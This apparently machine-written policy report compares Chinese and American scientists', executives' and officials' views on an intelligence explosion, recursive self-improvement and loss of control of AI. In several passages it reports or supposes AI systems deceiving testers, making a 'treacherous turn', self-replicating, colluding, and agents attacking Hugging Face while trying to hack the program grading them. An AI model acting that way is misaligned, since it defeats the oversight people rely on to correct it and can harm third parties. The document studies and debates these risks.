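Chan and colleagues, who published their paper on 28 September 2026, had some data on how much AI contributed to AI research, which Liu and colleagues lacked in 2021. They report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and say that people should take seriously even the possibility of full automation in that time.

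These figures come from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote the paper. The Greek site InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. The paper therefore does not state company policy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the paper as a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge programme.

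Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated laboratory would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. The estimate is the first number divided by the second. It could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

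To work out whether such a workforce would keep speeding up progress, they write the growth of software quality, *A*, as

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software gives the laboratory more or better researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. This is the same as the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, being greater than 1.

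The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the tenfold speed-up takes about nine doublings, or 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three, the data don't rule out that progress would fade. The figures also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the real *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would make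 *r* higher. One study measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in the field.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They add that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and that the calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. Data may be a serious obstacle, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the answer, but checking answers in biology requires slower and more expensive experiments.

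They also write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, correctly reported that they consider such an explosion far from certain. The calculation is a good reason to collect better data and prepare early, but it is too uncertain to serve as a forecast.

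### When "consciousness" means having goals

Liu and colleagues use "consciousness" in at least three ways. In their section on risk, a conscious AGI improves itself and makes its own decisions. Later, they say engineers should aim for AGI to "learn to learn" and so develop a consciousness like that of human beings. The Logogram essay suggests that here they mean whatever allows people to learn from a few examples. When they ask whether a conscious AGI would be a legal subject or someone's property, they seem to mean consciousness in the ordinary sense.

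Replacing "consciousness" with "pursuing its own goals" makes these uses easier to tell apart. A warning that people may be unable to control an AI that pursues its own goals makes sense, and Russell or Bengio could have written it. But asking whether such an AI is property makes much less sense, because a chess program also pursues a goal and nobody doubts that someone can own it.

The confusion affects Liu and colleagues' argument when they adopt Bostrom's "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's version, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. The AI needs goals and a plan, but it doesn't need to be conscious. Liu and colleagues write that the danger arises once AI surpasses humans in all abilities "and possesses consciousness". Read literally, this would make an unconscious AI safe however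 capable it was. Nothing else in their argument supports that conclusion. For example, they point out that an AGI could adapt its behaviour to what it knows, so people could learn little from good early test results about how it would act later, and this applies equally to a machine without consciousness.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). The Logogram essay interprets "subjective consciousness" as long-term goals, an awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. This reading is probably right, because Zhang was talking about machines that people could no longer control. But a reader who took the phrase literally might conclude that the danger will begin only when somebody builds a machine that can feel.

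In a speech in Shanghai, Hinton said that people are creating agents that will want two things: "first is to survive, and second is to achieve the goals we assign" (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Two years earlier, Bengio warned the US Senate about the same drive to survive.

Some Chinese scientists also describe the danger without mentioning consciousness. In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, according to MIRI. A month later, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets limits and early warning signs for strategic deception, self-replication, collusion between systems, and AI research that runs without human control. The laboratory then tested 18 models for signs of crossing those limits. Concordia AI, which describes this work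 in detail, is not a neutral observer because it helped write the framework. Engineers can test whether a model copies itself, but they have no accepted test for consciousness. In this respect, the laboratory's work is closer to Chan and colleagues' paper than to the Chinese paper of 2021.

### Losing control of weak machines and strong ones

In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

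Zhang meant something much less extreme than this suggests, though it sounds more alarming than anything Hinton said in Shanghai. He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably and that their designers cannot fully explain, and he worried about biased algorithms and fraud with faked videos. People could still switch off the systems he described. He thought at the time that nobody would misuse AI to make weapons, a danger that Amodei emphasised to the Senate a year later. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress how unreliable they are.

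On another occasion Zhang warned of an extreme risk in almost the same words, saying that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them".

Chan and colleagues connect present faults with a future loss of control. A badly designed AI could "poison" the development of its successors by passing on its faults to systems that people find harder to supervise. Researchers may also come to rely on AI to check other AI, although Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, quotes co-author Dawn Song as saying that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human abilities alone are not enough. The paper by Chan and colleagues gives her affiliation as Berkeley, while 정 calls her a vice-president of Meta.

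The most direct Chinese warning of extinction came from Zeng Yi, who told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. In the long term, he said, "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a March 2024 interview he compared a superintelligence looking at people with people looking at ants. He then described AI competing with humans for resources as something "many people believe", and may not have meant it as his own prediction. MIRI, which campaigns on these dangers, quotes it as part of his views. Zeng's work also extends beyond extreme risks. He is now dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* describes a lecture he gave to its students on a subject closer to the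 UN's development aims.

Chan and colleagues mention extinction only as the most extreme of several possible outcomes of a loss of control. Hinton is less cautious and has long put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% or more. That figure is his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation like the one in the 2026 paper.

### Obedience, care and stronger shields

Liu and colleagues want an AGI to serve people passively and not to learn on its own initiative. They propose explicit limits on its actions and a monitoring system that would interrupt it whenever it departed from the right values. But they doubt that rules would be enough. If engineers told an AI to make people smile, it might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, and nobody could foresee every such case. So they also want to give a superintelligence an innate wish not to harm people.

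They are much less clear about how to give AI human values. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules at random and keep the best, a feasible method, but in the next paragraph they write that only emulating a whole human brain could reproduce how people came to have those values. The Logogram essay describes the paper as conceptually confused, which is true of this passage.

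Zhang Bo has said that machines need some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". If he is right, the passive AGI that Liu and colleagues want could not be very intelligent. Zhang still recommends thorough evaluations and supervision at every stage from research to use.

Hinton has also proposed an alternative to making AI obedient, which is to give it "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even after it became more intelligent than they are. He made the proposal in August 2025, as Zhang (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. It is almost the same idea as the innate wish that Liu and colleagues describe. Neither proposal includes a tested method for building such a machine.

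Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" calls for AI capability and safety to advance equally, which would produce a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Zhou argues that present research falls well below this line because it neglects safety. Neither capability nor safety has an agreed unit, however, so a laboratory cannot use the graph to decide when to stop. In 2025 Zhou tried to make the idea more specific by proposing a five-level scale for AGI with safety standards for each level. For example, a level-four system, which can outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on its own behaviour and improve it.

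Zhou's laboratory has put considerable effort into this research, though some of the results are less new than their names suggest. He wants developers to "make safe AI" rather than add safety afterwards. According to the Logogram essay, the laboratory's main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, does not obviously differ from other advanced models in its basic training methods.

Huang has supported two policies that are hard to combine. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he said that people should respond to a sharp spear by building a stronger shield, not by blunting the spear. He could argue that a pause gives people time to build shields, but he does not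 seem to have done so. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research, so its work does not clearly show his preference for defence.

Most of the proposals in the September 2026 paper are for governments. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and suggest placing independent auditors inside the companies. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, require isolated networks for some experiments and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government might use these powers to slow down every company except a favoured one.

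The Chinese scientists write more about how to build safe machines and less about how the state should supervise the companies that build them. This may be partly because they don't need to persuade anyone that the state is allowed to supervise companies. Timing also explains part of the difference. In 2021 Liu and colleagues were discussing a hypothetical technology, while Chan and colleagues were writing about companies that had already handed over much of their programming to AI. Even so, both groups accept that an intelligence explosion might happen and want people to steer it.

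### How soon, and whether at all

Scientists in China were arguing about AGI well before ChatGPT. In 2018 a China Computer Federation newsletter published an article on the subject by Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, and a reply by Huang in the next issue. According to Liu and colleagues, one side argued that recent progress came from narrow AI, that mainstream researchers did not treat AGI as a goal, and that nobody should actively pursue it. The other side answered that humanity would not be satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could stop intelligence from evolving. Liu and colleagues also cite the mathematician Xu Zongben, who thought autonomous intelligence would take several decades, and Zhang Bo, who thought the basic methods of AI were flawed and real AI was still very far off.

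Zhang is therefore both a sceptic and someone who warns of catastrophe, as is Gao Wen. According to Sheehan, Gao spoke at WAIC three years after the 2021 paper and described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen called there for an urgent shift towards safety research. Gao's two positions may be consistent, because a disaster can be distant and still be likely unless people prepare for it. Huang's forecasts have stayed at around 2045 for a decade. In 2024 he said that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can do, many times faster, and wondered what would be left for people.

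Western scientists who warn of extreme risks tend to expect AGI sooner. Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, whose members work on American national security. In it, he considers AI likely to reach human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks if present trends continue. This forecast does not depend on a new discovery, whereas Zhang Bo thinks AI will first need better methods.

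Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with them about the danger and considers warnings of extinction greatly exaggerated. He has long argued that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a reliable understanding of the physical world. He took no part in the September 2026 paper (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has similar doubts about language models, but he has called for strict regulation and signed the same pause letter as Huang. Despite his doubts about AGI, he fears what people will do with unreliable technology.

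Among Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun's position is closest to LeCun's. Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Like LeCun, he rejects large language models as a route to AGI. He criticizes today's leading companies but still wants to reach AGI, using systems that learn from little data and understand causes.

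The doubts about language models only partly answer Chan and colleagues. An AI system could be bad at household chores and still be very good at AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and often produces results that are easy to measure. But a few research tasks that AI cannot do might hold up all the rest. Chan and colleagues admit that they have no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. If LeCun and Zhu are right about what language models lack, that weakness would show up in the tasks that remain hard to automate.

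Other senior scientists put different problems first. Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, gave an English-language interview to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* during WAIC in July 2026. The university's summary of the interview, 环球时报英文版专访龚克教授 (2026), lists the safety of robots and other AI in the physical world among his main concerns, along with the gaps between rich and poor countries in infrastructure, digital access and AI. He wanted China to help close those gaps, for instance by training engineers in Africa.

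## What the heads of AI companies say, and who stays silent

The heads of the leading American AI companies now say publicly that people could lose control of AI, and some of them want to slow its development. Chinese company leaders also talk about AGI and superintelligence, but their best-known statements are mostly about opportunity, jobs and openness. This difference looks larger than the one between the two countries' scientists, though part of it may reflect which statements journalists and researchers have looked for.

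### Amodei's case for slowing down

In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the risks from autonomous AI were too distant for policymakers to address directly, but by September 2026 he considered them urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

One of his reasons is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build the next generation. He says that if nobody checks this process, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, so companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He was describing an early stage, when people were still closely involved in most of Anthropic's research and development.

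His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei emphasises that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that they tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it assumes that capability will rise quickly while alignment stays as it is. He hopes a slowdown would prevent that.

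Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when Huang Tiejun and others called for one, because the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone in a significant way and researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He believes researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

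He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
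2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions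 about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on evaluators they both trust.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published that November, outlines legislation for the plan. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and to pace the frontier as a whole. He announced what Anthropic would do without a law, too. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. For the law, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days.

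Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach dangerous levels. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks. The real delay would probably be shorter, since Anthropic could keep using the previous model for its research during each wait. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and a small first step.

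### OpenAI, Meta and the employees

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the present pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. He considers two responses, according to Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Companies could keep building more capable systems while strengthening alignment, monitoring and human oversight, or they could coordinate a slowdown when they need time to build confidence in their safety measures. Pachocki wants to combine the two, with development moving as fast as confidence in safety allows. He suggests that companies' voluntary policies may have to become mandatory standards, enforced with help from auditors, governments or international bodies.

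Pachocki also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common before the industry agrees on common safety thresholds, according to HK01's *OpenAI首席科學家警告︰AI或很快能「自我進化」 籲業界放緩開發*, a Hong Kong report based on Bloomberg's. OpenAI hopes to build a true automated AI researcher in less than two years, according to the same report, so it is working towards the process that its chief scientist may want to slow.

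Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been briefer. He agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had discussed this a great deal in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But around the time of Pachocki's post, he told Bloomberg Television that the industry had not done enough to explain AI's benefits, according to HK01.

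Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving," according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. HeadTopics' *Metaワン氏のAI超知能への警告と再帰的自己改善への懸念*, a Japanese summary, reports that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control if recursive self-improvement ran without limits, or if a superintelligence were a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He does not regard this future as inevitable, and he said that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, by several months for safety reasons, according to the same summary.

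Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees with Amodei about the remedy. HeadTopics reports that he wants AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. This might slow self-improvement without a treaty or a new law, but nobody would check how each company divided its computing power. It would also suit Meta, which earns its money from its many users.

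Employees had already been pressuring the executives. In July 2026, staff at American AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used the same phrase for his plan two months later. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and said that neither was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon adds that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but if he is right, the public statements of American company heads understate their fears.

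### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants the United States to slow down AI development and increase its lead over China. He wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to give themselves breathing room, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. To protect the lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes this demand and the Chinese commerce ministry's angry reply. He also wants stronger measures against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

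He does not see a contradiction. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he still feared a race, but that one was most likely if the two countries were about even, because both would then have a rational reason to keep pushing ahead.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic of such a race as a prisoner's dilemma. They give each outcome points, of which only the order matters. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country therefore scores higher by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and end up with 2 points when they could have had 3.

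Amodei would resolve this dilemma by making sure that China cannot catch up, so that the United States can hold back without ending up with nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing at all, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, and because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, can change what the rival does.

In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would also help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The lead Anthropic hoped for is roughly two to four times that gap.

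Slowing AI development may conflict less with keeping the American lead over China than it seems to. Chinese companies save time by following the leaders, for example by distilling their models or adopting proven methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than many people expect. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China and still stay ahead.

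Amodei's claim about what would happen if China led is weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these. The second question is a good objection to Amodei in particular, because he warns in the same essay that people may lose control of AI.

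Company leaders have used China to support different conclusions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Altman and Amodei as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. OpenAI has also argued against specific regulations, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would harm the United States in the race. Amodei supports regulation, but he writes in the November essay that stopping AI development would be undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In January 2026 he went further and suggested using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A Chinese executive who read that would have reason to distrust his later call for global coordination.

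### What the Americans gain from warning

*AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site 天极网, raises the suspicion that when a company warns that its product may soon be able to take over the internet, it is also showing investors how powerful the product is. The article appeared after Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown that summer. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion. In February, it had dropped a promise to pause training if it could not control the risks, because its competitors were not slowing down. The article takes the risks seriously but finds Anthropic's conduct hard to reconcile with its advice.

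*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the American executives of wanting to maintain their market dominance. As evidence, its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the executives' companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to list their shares. These facts are relevant, but the newspaper has its own interest in discrediting people who want to keep chips from China.

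Chip controls and action against distillation would mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Limits on progress that the leading companies set among themselves could also protect them from newcomers. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, may find something that embarrasses Anthropic, and a six-week delay is expensive for a company whose models go out of date within months. Still, investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced these measures.

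In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that its racing encourages others to race as well. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, but he concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

None of this shows that the warnings are insincere. Three years before his company sold shares to the public, Amodei told senators how difficult it is to control AI, and Coxon, who gave up his job, says the fear is real. The commercial motive gives more reason to doubt the proposals that would weaken competitors than to doubt that the speakers are worried.

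### What Chinese company leaders have said

Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), the chief executive of Alibaba, said at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only the beginning. He described the ultimate goal as a superintelligence (超级人工智能) that would improve itself and surpass people in every respect, and he gave this as a reason to build more data centres. Amodei later described a similar process of self-improvement but wanted to slow it down.

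DeepSeek's leaders have said much less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an indicator of how openly companies discuss such risks, and found that DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss them. That November Chen Deli (陈德里), a senior researcher at the company, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. His main concern was that AI would take over people's jobs. This was a serious warning, but it was not about people losing control of AI.

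Another DeepSeek employee, an engineer who worked on the company's V4.1 models, has responded directly to Amodei. He rejected the idea of slowing down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, NDTV Profit reports, citing *Nikkei Asia*. His objection is about who would control the technology if development slowed, and it is unclear from this whether he also thinks an AI system could escape control.

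*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, December 2026) reported that Chinese AI experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures, trustworthy systems and global cooperation. The headline refers to "leaders", but the experts' views are not necessarily those of company heads.

Chinese companies have also expressed concern collectively, by signing voluntary safety commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 companies that signed in December 2024, although DeepSeek was missing from the second round in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Signing is little evidence of what a particular founder thinks, since a company can endorse safety in writing while its leaders say almost nothing about extreme risks themselves.

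### Why the Chinese leaders might say less

The gap may be smaller than it appears from English-language sources, because Chinese company heads, like Chinese scientists, give many speeches and interviews that nobody translates. Wu's speech attracted foreign attention because Alibaba is a large listed company, but remarks by the founders of Moonshot or MiniMax on a Chinese podcast might go unnoticed abroad. To test this, researchers could choose the same number of executives in each country, collect everything they said publicly in their own language over the same two years, and count how often they mentioned loss of control.

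Political caution could plausibly explain DeepSeek's silence. Reuters reported that the company was told not to speak to the media without approval. A rule like this would keep its leaders quiet about every subject, so we couldn't infer their opinion of extreme risks from their silence. The subject is clearly not forbidden in China, since senior scientists such as Zheng Nanning and Zeng Yi have raised it in public. If politics explains the gap, the pressure must fall more on companies than on professors. One could test this by comparing what DeepSeek's staff said before and after the instruction, and by looking at what former employees say after moving abroad.

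Commercial position may matter at least as much. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They cannot recall a released model, so a founder who said that people might lose control of it would be criticising his own business. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers and can present their caution as a reason to trust them. The Chinese companies also have less money to spare. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six largest together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and a slowdown would come while they are trying to catch up.

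If releasing model weights makes companies less willing to discuss the danger, a Chinese company that stopped releasing them should become more willing, and American companies with open models should be quieter than those with closed ones. Share prospectuses are another source, since companies have to disclose serious risks to investors. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so researchers can compare their prospectuses with Anthropic's.

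Chinese developers' distance from the frontier could also explain some of the silence, but not all of it. Amodei's new sense of urgency came partly from watching AI do research inside his own company, and Chinese developers may not have seen this in theirs yet. They are six to seven months behind, so they should start to see it in the spring of 2027, and their leaders should then begin to sound more like him. However, Amodei was already worried in 2023, when his models were far weaker than the ones Chinese companies release today. Those companies' leaders can also read the reports on the Hugging Face attack, even if nothing similar has happened in their own laboratories.

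Disbelief is the hardest explanation to test, because a founder who thinks the danger is imaginary and one who keeps his fears private may both say nothing. Internal decisions would help distinguish them, such as a decision to quietly hold back a model after it deceived its testers, or to give safety researchers a large share of the company's computing power. Researchers could also survey senior staff at companies in both countries anonymously, so that respondents would not need to please regulators or investors.

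## What officials and official documents say

Chinese officials seem to have written more about losing control of AI than the heads of Chinese AI companies have. In the United States, company heads have written more than officials. They describe the danger at length, while some members of Congress discuss it and the president has mocked it. Both governments still put growth and national security first, and most of what they have published about extreme risks is not binding.

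### What binds and what doesn't

Companies must follow laws and mandatory standards. Regulators use guidance to describe what they hope companies will do, and leaders use speeches to set priorities for officials. A remark by one politician commits only that politician. Neither country has put much about extreme risks into national law.

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that promises state support for research, better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to study the idea further, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).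 In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, told a UN meeting that research on the law was speeding up.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of a model AI law, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. In an essay described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, he cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence as a reason for this "safety valve". He also acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law. His proposal indicates what people close to the drafting are discussing, and suggests that the government does not already have a clear power of this kind.

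Joe Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California, where the largest American AI companies are based, has a more specific rule, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes state laws and the companies' own policies as filling the gap left by the lack of uniform federal rules.

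### One warning in three versions

The best record of official Chinese thinking about loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafts it under the guidance of the CAC and has published a new version every September since 2024. TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. For the third version, it brought in research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

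The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that companies do not have to follow it. But regulators can measure companies against it, he said, so a prudent company will check itself first. The interview is preserved in Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

The table below traces the warning about loss of control. The first two rows are based on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, and the third is based on the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

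| Version | What AI might do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control | In future; the drafters could not rule it out |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | In future |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Improve itself recursively, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, or in a direction they did not expect | Self-improvement has begun; the rest is an open question |

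Version 2.0's mention of a leap made the warning more urgent, because a leap would give people less time to notice the change and respond. That year, TC260 also added a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

Version 3.0 goes further and treats recursive self-improvement as a fact. It says that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency, and that people should watch carefully whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. English readers may get a weaker impression, because the summary printed with Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that AI "may show" such a trend, whereas the Chinese verb (显现出) comes with 已, "already". The Chinese wording is close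 to a warning in the scientist Zheng Nanning's speech in Shanghai a year earlier, though this doesn't prove that he influenced the drafters.

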